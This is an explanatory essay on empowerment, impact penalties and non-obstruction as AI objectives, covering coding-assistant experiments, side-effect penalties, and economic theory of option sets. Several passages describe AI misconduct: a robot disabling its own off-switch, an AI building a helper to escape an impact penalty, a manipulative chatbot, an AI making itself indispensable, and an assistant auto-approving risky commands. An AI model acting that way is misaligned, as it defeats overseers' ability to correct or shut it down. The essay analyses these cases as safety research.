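| Measure | Doors work, person varies | Doors open onto random rooms, person varies | Doors work, person always takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Spread of random futures | High | High | High |
| Entropic or immediate choice | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
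| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A robot rewarded for spread or choice has no reason to repair doors that lead to random rooms. Rewarding effective empowerment gives it a reason, but doesn't protect options that a person isn't using. If someone always takes door A, the robot can lock the other three without losing any reward. Myers and colleagues see this dependence on actual behaviour as an advantage, because the assistant concentrates on states that people try to reach. That is reasonable if people's habits reflect what they will want later. If they don't, the measure loses much of the appeal of option preservation, which was that it let people change their minds.

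### A coding assistant that stops where the next step is hard to guess

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which shares several authors with the 2024 work, took the idea from grids and cooking games to a practical use of AI, in which a language model completes a programmer's code. Such an assistant often makes a wrong assumption early in a long block, and the programmer has to repair the code that follows. The researchers wanted it to write the obvious part and leave the decisions to the programmer.

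They prepared the training examples in four steps. (A *token* is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write.)

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable each following token is, given only the text before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, and stop just before the product falls below 2⁻ᶯ, where η is a threshold the designer chooses.
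4. Train the assistant to write exactly those tokens after the cut, and then stop.

The third step is equivalent to finding the longest continuation whose negative log-likelihood stays below η. Suppose a program breaks off after "for i in", and the next tokens are "range", "(" and "n", with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.6. The running product is 0.95, then 0.93, then 0.56. With η = 0.32, the product must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write "range(" and let the programmer choose what goes inside the brackets. Because the product shrinks with every token, the assistant also stops during long stretches of predictable tokens, after seven if each has a probability of 97%.

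The connection to empowerment is that the information the person's next token carries about the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. The token's negative log-likelihood is a rough estimate of this entropy from a single example.

The researchers tested the assistant on 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One had learned the threshold rule with η = 4. The other had no extra training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens each.

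| | Threshold rule | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference's p-value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. People also tended to rate the first assistant's suggestions as more relevant, but not significantly so. The reported 31% higher acceptance rate is the relative difference between 8.08% and 6.18%. People accepted fewer suggestions in total from the first assistant, roughly 17 each against 21, because it made far fewer.

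With η = 4, the limit on the running product is only about 6%, so this assistant kept writing well past the point where the earlier example stopped. The stricter value of 0.32 comes from a simulated experiment in which a larger language model played the programmer. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion, then write up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows how many of 554 competitive programming problems it solved. The baselines included assistants trained to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30. They also included untrained assistants with and without a length limit.

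| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Threshold rule | Next 20 tokens | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

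The threshold rule did best in every row, although its lead in the top row is within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a baseline that had learned from the same programs. Only the second row shows a gain of about that size over the 20-token assistant, and the average gain across the six rows is about 107%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

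These numbers have other limitations. The experiment didn't include a programmer working without an assistant, so it ranks the assistants but doesn't show that any of them helped. The model that played the programmer had also written the programs the assistant learned from, which made the simulated programmer's next move unusually easy to predict. Results from simulated users can also be misleading. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared general-purpose assistants that had trained with different simulated users. An assistant trained with one simulator won only 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, while an assistant trained with another won 58.1%.

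### Empowerment, or a good rule for when to stop?

The simulated results show that where a suggestion ends matters. Assistants trained to write fixed or random lengths of the same programs did worse, so short suggestions alone don't explain the gain. The study with real people can't separate these explanations because its two assistants differed in their training and in the length and number of their suggestions. People may have preferred being interrupted less.

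Acceptance is not a reliable sign of help either. When Llama 3.3 70B simulated the programmer, it accepted suggestions more often from untrained assistants with a ten-token limit than from the threshold rule, but solved fewer problems with the untrained assistants. The human study reports what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not how much of the problem they solved. Preference is also weak evidence of help. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

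A further doubt is that the measure used in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* ignores whether a person's choice makes any difference later. The paper sets γ to zero, so only the next state counts. That state contains the token the person has just written, so their effective empowerment is simply the entropy of their next token, the same quantity as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice. This entropy measures how hard the person is to predict. A programmer who might call a variable "total", "sum" or "result" is hard to predict, but the program will run the same way whichever they choose.

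The opposite error could be worse. Suppose an AI agent has to ask a person before each risky command, and the person approves 99 requests out of 100. Each answer is easy to predict and carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so under the threshold rule an assistant would approve the requests itself. Yet each answer decides whether a command runs, so the person's empowerment at that moment is 1 bit, and the purpose of asking is to allow the rare refusal. The researchers suggest extending their method to agents that carry out an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. This is mostly harmless in a code editor, where people can delete a bad suggestion, but it might not be with a live database.

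So the coding experiments give decent evidence for a rule about when an assistant should stop writing. But the rule also makes sense simply as a way to avoid guessing, and the experiments don't test any prediction that would distinguish empowerment from this simpler explanation.

### Does a higher score mean more ability?

Researchers can also measure an AI agent's own empowerment and check whether agents with high scores perform well. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* does this for language models that act on their own. It uses the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues, but first converts text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same state. In small puzzles where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly, their estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the true values, with correlations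 between 0.80 and 0.94.

They then compared four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. In three of the four domains, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, the two were unrelated. The researchers suspect that the shopping tasks were hard because they required reasoning about prices, and being able to reach more pages doesn't help with that. Across all domains together, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than for measures based only on how varied an agent's behaviour was.

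We can learn more about what the score measures from the exceptions. One model did badly on the Reddit tasks but scored well because it visited real websites outside the test in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test, the smallest models scored highest because they invented invalid commands, and the estimate counted the many different error messages that resulted as influence over the world. If designers rewarded an assistant for raising its user's score on such a measure, it might earn a high reward by giving the user software that fails in a different way after every mistake.

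The score was better at identifying important moments. In a version of one website that required a login, the score rose sharply when an agent typed a valid password and stayed low when the password was wrong, even though the task gave no reward for logging in. This could help people notice when an AI gains more access than they intended, without listing every such case in advance.

The direct evidence from people in these experiments comes from the 20 Lunar Lander players and the 18 programmers. It suggests that assistants with these substitute rewards can be useful for a few minutes at a time without knowing what someone is trying to do. But the experimenters gave every participant one fixed goal. Nobody had a reason to switch goals, so neither study could show whether the assistant had kept other options open.

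## Can an AI be penalised for closing off options?

The assistants in those studies earned reward for widening someone's choices. Under an impact penalty, the AI instead has an ordinary job, such as carrying a box across a room, and loses reward when it closes off options along the way. This approach is appealing because designers can usually describe a job but can't list everything the AI should leave alone while doing it. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used simulated grids, so they are now useful mostly for their ideas and the problems they exposed.

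Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the AI's reward at every step:

reward = *r* − β × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the job, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty lets a robot break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette is worth enough, whereas an outright ban on irreversible steps would never allow it.

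### Counting what can no longer be reached

One simple choice for *d* is whether the AI could still get back to the baseline. But then the robot pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, and once its job requires one irreversible step, it has nothing more to lose. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

*d* = the average, over all states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

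*R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the AI could get from state *x* to state *s*. It equals γⁿ if getting there takes *n* steps and 0 if *s* can't be reached. With γ = 1, *R* depends only on whether the AI could ever reach *s*. Taking the larger of the difference and zero means only losses count, so an easier route to one state can't make up for losing another.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room of ten squares. The short route takes three steps, but on one of them the robot squeezes past a table and knocks a vase off it. The long route takes six steps and leaves the vase alone. The robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 for each step, and staying put earns 0. The world has 20 states, because the robot can be on any of ten squares and the vase can be whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot could reach all 20. Afterwards it can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken. With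 γ = 1, breaking the vase therefore gives *d* = 0.5. If the robot pays for this once, on the step that breaks the vase, its totals are:

- short route: 10 − 3 − 0.5β = 7 − 0.5β
- long route: 10 − 6 = 4

The long route is better when β is above 6. If something blocks the long route, the short one is still better than staying put as long as β is below 14. So with β = 10, the robot breaks the vase only if the long route is blocked. With β = 5 it breaks the vase even when the long route is open, and with β = 20 it abandons the job if only the short route is open.

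Finding this range may be hard in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each test world and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted, but nobody would have such a measure outside a test.

The relative reachability penalty also doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. A robot that had already broken nine vases would have almost no reason to avoid breaking the next one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might help, but somebody would have to find out which states those are.

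A penalty on lost empowerment would have a different gap, because empowerment is a number of bits that doesn't depend on which outcomes are available. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that saves a dish of sushi from the end of a conveyor belt by putting a vase in its place. The vase breaks, but the robot's empowerment could stay the same. Relative reachability counts the states lost with the vase, whatever the robot has gained.

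### Scores on random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the AI a list of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. Whenever it considers an action, it works out how much that action would change the best score it could still achieve on each one, compared with doing nothing:

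penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

reward = *r* − λ × penalty ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable utility for goal *i* after the AI takes action *a* in state *s*. Dividing by the total turns the penalty into a proportion, and λ has the same role as β. Suppose the robot with the vase has two auxiliary goals, to keep the vase whole and to stand by the window, and could score 10 on each. Breaking the vase reduces the first score to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the proportion is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

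In the experiments, each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random score between 0 and 1. None was likely to resemble "don't break things", but as few as five were enough to stop a robot from jamming a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

They compared their method with relative reachability in five small worlds, each designed to tempt the robot into one kind of bad behaviour:

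| Test | Behaviour to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Jamming a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
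| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The Correction test shows why a penalty should count gains in attainable utility as well as losses. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. When Turner and colleagues changed their own method to count only losses, it failed the test too. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar test.

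But a penalty that counts gains also discourages improvements. If a robot repairs a stuck door, it can reach more states than before and is penalised for the increase. Such a penalty suits an AI that should leave things roughly as they are, but hinders one that is supposed to give people more options.

The table is weaker evidence about states versus goals than it seems. Relative reachability failed Correction because it counted only losses, and failed Offset because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it counted gains as well as losses and used their baseline.

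Their own method also needed help to pass: a perfect simulator of each world and the ability to look nine steps ahead. A version without the simulator failed Correction because it compared only one step of disabling the switch with one step of doing nothing. A robot that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so the two options look almost equally good. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, with their discount factor of 0.996, the attainable utilities are 250 and 249. The robot is therefore penalised for a difference of only 1, even though it would have been turned off if it had left the switch alone.

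### What would have happened otherwise

Each choice of baseline creates its own bad incentive. If the baseline is the starting state, the AI is penalised for changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues put a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi towards a customer. Eating the sushi would be irreversible, so with this baseline the robot took the dish off the belt. Turner and colleagues' method, with the same baseline, stopped the pallet in the Interference test.

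If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, it can leave the sushi alone without penalty, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline causes the failure in the Offset test, where a vase is moving towards the end of a belt and will break unless the robot lifts it off, which earns a reward. Once the robot has saved the vase, it may be penalised at every later step because the vase is broken in the baseline. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoids the problem, because a robot that has saved a vase could still break it and so has lost no options.

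A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. The AI is penalised for an action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing it later. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline also includes the fall, so the robot isn't penalised for breaking it. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen with and without the action if the AI did nothing afterwards, and to compare the two.

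*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this remedy is incomplete, using the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will blow in and break a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

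Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash. According to the 2018 paper, this AI would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out a future task. Each possible task is to reach one state, and all are equally likely. When nothing is random, a task adds this amount:

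γ to the power of max(*n*, *n*′)

Here *n* is the number of steps the task would take from where the AI has left the world, and *n*′ is the number it would take if the AI had done nothing from the beginning. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would take two steps by default, which is worth 0.81. The AI gets only 0.59 if its actions make the task take five steps, and it gets the same amount if the task would take five steps by default and the AI shortens it to two. Tasks that would be impossible by default add nothing, so the AI has no reason to take the sushi.

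In the experiments, a robot with this reward left the sushi alone, while one without the baseline took it every time. When a neural network estimated the values, the first robot took the sushi an average of 0.05 times per run and the second took it 0.64 times. In a puzzle with two boxes, the exact method reduced the number of boxes stuck in bad positions from two to none, and the network reduced it to an average of 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory.

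This baseline also starts from the beginning, so the future-task reward gives a robot a reason to close the front door, but it may also give the robot a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Both actions undo something the robot did, but returning the vase defeats the purpose of the job, and the robot can't tell the two cases apart without knowing that purpose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest writing the job's reward so that the robot keeps receiving it as long as the vase is safe.

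Random events cause a further problem. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The robot should not interfere when this happens, but the rest of the time it should avoid knocking over the vase. To do both, it would need information about whether the visitor will come this time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to provide that outside a simulation.

### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

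*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for building or clearing patterns. The researchers also recorded how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward.

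An agent moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary goal, because learning a random score for every state would have taken too long. The table compares the result with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Disturbance of green cells, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
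|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Clear red cells | About 75% | About the same |

So a single goal that nobody had chosen for its content could reduce damage considerably, sometimes without making the agent worse at its task. A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting grid protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent with this penalty always earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

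The auxiliary goal was not entirely random, because it drew on a compact summary of the game that the network had learned. A truly random combination of what was on the screen mostly did worse. Using more than two auxiliary goals also gave poor results, which surprised Turner and colleagues, since more goals had helped in the small worlds. They tested the agents mainly in the environments used for training.

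A later paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five objectives for an AI that lets people correct it: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation. It no longer has to protect the off-switch by itself, because the AI has a separate objective for that. Large gaps between the objectives' weights stop the AI from trading a more important objective for a less important one.

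### Building a helper to escape the penalty

All these penalties depend on what the AI itself could do. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong objected that an AI could avoid them by building another agent, and he worked through the details in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

In his example, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised for any change in how quickly it could reach a red one. The penalty uses a stepwise baseline, under which doing nothing is never penalised. The robot builds a helper from nearby parts and programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely. During the building, the robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. Once the helper is running, the robot stands still for good and incurs no penalty, whatever the helper does.

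Comparing longer simulated futures, or using a baseline in which the robot never acted, puts some limits on the helper. But the robot can still get round a penalty on gains. Suppose the quickest way to the blue button runs past the red one. The robot would be penalised for going that way, because it would come within easy reach of the red button, so it can stay where it is and send the helper instead. This works only if the robot can't redirect the helper on the way, since otherwise the helper's position would add to the robot's own abilities.

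A penalty on losses is harder to escape. If the robot gives its legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalised. Armstrong therefore concludes that the objection is a more serious problem for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability. However, counting only losses was also the reason relative reachability failed to protect the off-switch.

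The examples are tiny, and a helper that satisfied dozens of auxiliary goals at once would be harder to design. Building it might also use up resources and so incur a penalty. But Armstrong worked out these tricks by hand, and a capable AI might find better ones. The AI might not need a helper at all. For example, a robot that first made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

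Designers could count the helper's abilities too, but they would then have to define a helper. The robot could get a similar result by rolling a boulder down the corridor, and it is hard to write a rule that separates a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum from a helper that can't turn because of its program. A rule that counted every other agent as a helper would include people, giving the AI a reason to stop them from becoming more capable.

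### Whose options?

Preserving the AI's own abilities often protects people as well. A broken vase is lost to everyone, and in the Damage test the robot avoided the person because knocking them over would have changed what it could achieve. The method in the 2020 SafeLife work preserves only the AI's own abilities, since it doesn't model any other agent. But when control passes from a person to the AI, the AI gains abilities that the person loses.

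Suppose the robot in the hall locks door B and keeps the key. It can unlock the door in one step, so the state in which the person is in room B is now one step further away for the robot. With γ = 0.99, relative reachability for that state falls by at most 1%. But the person can now enter room B only if the robot lets them. If the robot instead gives the person its keys and can't be sure of getting them back, it loses abilities, and the penalty may be much larger. The penalty therefore favours keeping control rather than handing it to the person.

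Alexander Turner's *non-obstruction*, also from 2020, is a test of what people can do. An AI passes if, for every goal *P* in a chosen set,

*V*(*P*, AI on) ≥ *V*(*P*, AI off)

*V*(*P*, AI on) is how well the person would do on average if they pursued *P* with the AI running, and *V*(*P*, AI off) is how well they would do if nobody had switched it on. A robot that locks door B fails, because someone who wanted room B would be worse off. A robot that carries everyone to room B passes for that goal but fails for the other three. Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, the test needs a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

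The result depends heavily on what would have happened with the robot switched off. Suppose that doors B, C and D would otherwise have rusted shut by the evening. If the robot arrives in the afternoon, oils all four doors and then locks those three for the night, it has obstructed nobody who would have left in the evening. It could have left every door open, but the test measures only whether people are worse off than they would have been without the robot. In a world already heading for disaster, an AI could pass the test while leaving people with very little.

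The test can also be too strict, because an AI fails if it makes even one goal harder to achieve. A robot that makes three rooms much easier to reach and the fourth slightly harder fails. Designers could allow a small loss on each goal, but they would have to decide how small.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, apply non-obstruction to shutting an AI down. Their version requires that the person do at least as well by letting the AI run as they would if it shut down, even if their values and behaviour changed. They prove that an AI meets this requirement for a broad class of such changes exactly when it does two things. It must shut down whenever someone tells it to (*obedience*), and it must ensure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than continuing (*vigilance*).

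A hypothetical chatbot illustrates the difference between control and good results. It manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still shuts down when it should because it has inferred what the user really wants. If the user came to care about being obeyed, the same chatbot would obstruct them.

Carey and Everitt compare running the AI with shutting it down after it has already acted, whereas Turner compares running it with never switching it on. The results differ if the robot replaces the locks in the hall with ones that only it can open, and then opens only door A. Shutting the robot down would leave the person stuck in the hall, so they are never worse off with it running, and the robot passes Carey and Everitt's test. It fails Turner's test if the original doors would have worked. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI could make itself indispensable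 in this way, so they add a requirement of *caution*, which says that shutting the AI down must not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level.

Designers could check vigilance or caution exactly only if they knew the person's true utility function, in which case they could usually just have the AI maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest that attainable utility preservation and future-task rewards could promote caution without this knowledge. But in their standard forms, both measure what the AI can still do, so they might barely penalise a robot for changing a person's locks and keeping the keys.

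## Are more options always better for people?

Most of the measures described so far treat an extra option as good for a person or, at worst, harmless. Economists have studied this assumption since at least the 1970s by trying to rank *menus*, the sets of options a person can choose from. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that any ranking of menus by the freedom they offer must simply count the options if it meets three reasonable-looking conditions.

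### Why three mild conditions lead to counting

- *No choice*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Some choice*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so if one menu offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third. In the hall with four doors, A alone offers as much freedom as C alone, by No choice. Adding B to both makes {A, B} equal to {B, C}, by Independence. Similarly, B alone equals D alone, and adding C to both makes {B, C} equal to {C, D}. So {A, B} equals {C, D}, and repeating such steps shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. Larger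 menus then rank above smaller ones because of Some choice. For example, {A, B} beats {A}, so adding C to both means {A, B, C} beats {A, C}, and therefore every other pair.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so it ranks menus in the same order as counting those outcomes does. Objections to ranking menus by counting therefore also apply to empowerment.

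Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive". *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) weakens their conditions to find out which one matters most. If adding a second option is allowed to leave freedom unchanged, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all menus tie. If, in addition, Independence covers only adding options and not removing them, options beyond some number, such as four, may add no freedom. None of these rankings distinguishes good options from bad ones, which requires giving up the No choice condition.

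### Which options should count?

The economist Amartya Sen objected to No choice, which treats all one-option menus as offering equal freedom, with an example about getting home from the office. Suppose in one case you can only walk, and in another you can only hop on one leg. Counting options gives both cases the same score, although most people would say you are freer when you can walk. Counting has the same problem with larger menus, because three dreadful jobs score as high as three fine ones.

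A simple reply is to score a menu by the option the person likes best. This deals with hopping, but it makes every other option worthless. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under this rule, she is equally well placed whether she picks it from a long list of attractive careers or has no alternative. An AI that used the rule would again have to work out what Jill wants and deliver it.

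Jones and Sugden suggested in 1982 that an option should count if some reasonable person in the same position might prefer it to everything else on the menu. Combining this idea with No choice leads to a contradiction. Every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so adding walking to a menu of only hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to a menu of only walking changes nothing. Walking alone therefore offers as much freedom as having both options, which offers more than hopping alone. But under No choice, walking alone and hopping alone offer equal freedom. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses a related impossibility result to argue against the view that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake.

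Even without No choice, a rule for comparing menus can produce a cycle. Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* studies a rule that pools the options from two menus and counts how many of the ones that matter in the pool come from each. Suppose one menu has three dull sandwiches, another has two concerts, and a third has one excellent dinner. Each option would appeal to somebody, but nobody would take a sandwich if they could have the dinner, so the sandwiches don't count when pooled with it. The sandwiches beat the concerts by three to two, the concerts beat the dinner by two to one, and the dinner beats the sandwiches by one to nil. An AI that kept replacing someone's menu with one that ranked higher under this rule would cycle through the three menus forever.

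Foster's own count avoids the circle. It starts from a list of preferences the person might turn out to have. A menu's score is the number of options, on or off the menu, that it can match or beat under every preference on the list. Here is how it works for the earlier example, in which the person will want either room A or room B tomorrow, with equal chance, and nothing else is worth anything:

| Doors left unlocked | Simple count | Foster's count | Average worth |
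|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| A, C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Here, Foster's count ranks the menus in the same order as their average worth. It won't always, because it ignores how likely each preference is. If the person were 99% likely to want A, door A alone and door B alone would still score 3 each.

The result also depends on which preferences are on the list. Foster's count ranks menus by their best option if the list has only one preference, and gives the same result as simply counting options if it includes every possible preference. So counting options is roughly equivalent to knowing nothing about what someone might want. A robot that does this is still making an assumption about human wishes, because it treats a wish to hop home as no less likely than a wish to walk.

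Similar options cause a separate problem, because three nearly identical gardens offer less choice than a garden, a library and a kitchen. Nehring and Puppe measure diversity by assigning a weight to each attribute that matters, then adding up the weights of the attributes that at least one option has. Suppose being outdoors and having books each have a weight of 4, and each place's unique features have a weight of 1. Two gardens then score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while a garden and a library score 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. Under this measure, a robot would gain little by painting one of two identical rooms red. But somebody has to choose the attributes and weights, and those choices carry much of the same information about what people care about.

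### Options for people who don't yet know what they'll want

In 1979, David Kreps gave a different account of why people value options. Suppose you are booking a restaurant for Friday. One serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. You may prefer fish today and still choose the third, because you don't know what you'll feel like eating on Friday. Ranking restaurants by their best option can't explain this choice, since the fish restaurant already serves your current favourite.

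Kreps considered people whose rankings of menus meet two conditions. Adding options never makes a menu worse for them, and an option that adds nothing to a menu also adds nothing to a larger menu containing it. He proved that such people rank menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and used this formula:

value of a menu = Σ (score of its best option under each taste)

The score can reflect both how likely a person is to have a taste and how much it would matter to satisfy it. Nehring and Puppe's diversity measure has the same form, with attributes in place of tastes. But the formula doesn't specify which tastes an AI should include, and different lists of tastes can explain the same choices.

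Not everyone meets the first condition. Someone who is trying to stop drinking may prefer a restaurant without a bar. Choosing can also be tiring, and Foster notes that extra options help only if their benefit outweighs the added burden of deciding.

It also matters who chooses. If chance picks from your menu, adding an option that is worse than average makes you worse off. In Foster's most extreme example, a mortal enemy picks, so you'd judge the menu by its worst option, and adding another could hurt you but never help. The idea that more options are never worse therefore depends on people being able to choose for themselves and understand the options.

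Nick Bostrom applied the case for flexibility to civilisation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He sees great option value in preserving, and preferably improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly, because people may be badly confused about what is ultimately valuable. This gives people who disagree about almost everything else a shared reason to avoid extinction or a permanent commitment to one set of values.

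The argument seems to me a good reason to avoid irreversible mistakes, but it gives much less support to maximising the number of reachable futures. A civilisation that invents a new way to destroy itself can reach more futures than before, and one reckless group may be able to choose for everyone. As in the hall, waiting helps only if people learn something and eventually act on it, even if acting closes off alternatives.

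### Would a patient person want the same things as a power-seeker?

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that an AI wouldn't need a detailed account of human values, because almost any long-term goal requires similar things first. Whether someone wants to write symphonies or explore space, it helps them to stay alive, learn, gain wealth and have allies. An AI that gave people these things could let them settle the rest. His claim is roughly that, for a wide range of values and as γ approaches 1,

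the best plan for Σ γᵗ *P*(*w*ₜ) ≈ the best plan for Σ γᵗ *V*(*w*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V* is how good that state is by the person's own values, *P* is how much power they have in it, and γ is the discount factor. Cannell points out that, as a result, an AI seeking power for itself would at first act much like one seeking power for people, so it would be very hard to tell them apart by what they say or do.

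The claim is easier to test if we use money to represent power. Suppose someone has £100, which grows by 5% a year. They can spend it all at once, at any time in the next 20 years, on something whose value to them is proportional to its price. At the end of the 20 years they die, and unspent money is worth nothing to them.

If a person has £100 that will grow to £265 in 20 years and they don't discount the future, they should wait and spend the £265 at the end. An AI that maximises their wealth would also favour waiting, but on the last day it would favour keeping the money. If their yearly discount factor, γ, is 0.9, they should spend the £100 immediately, because £265 in 20 years is worth only about £32 to them now. The AI's objective then conflicts with theirs from the start. The same happens if they are perfectly patient but have a 10% chance of dying each year. In this example, waiting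 makes sense only if γ is above about 0.95.

Living forever doesn't solve the problem. A perfectly patient immortal would always do better by waiting one more year, but would never get anything if they kept waiting. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) makes this objection about humanity in general. If an AI's objective is always for people to have power later, the objective never favors using that power now, so people never get to use it.

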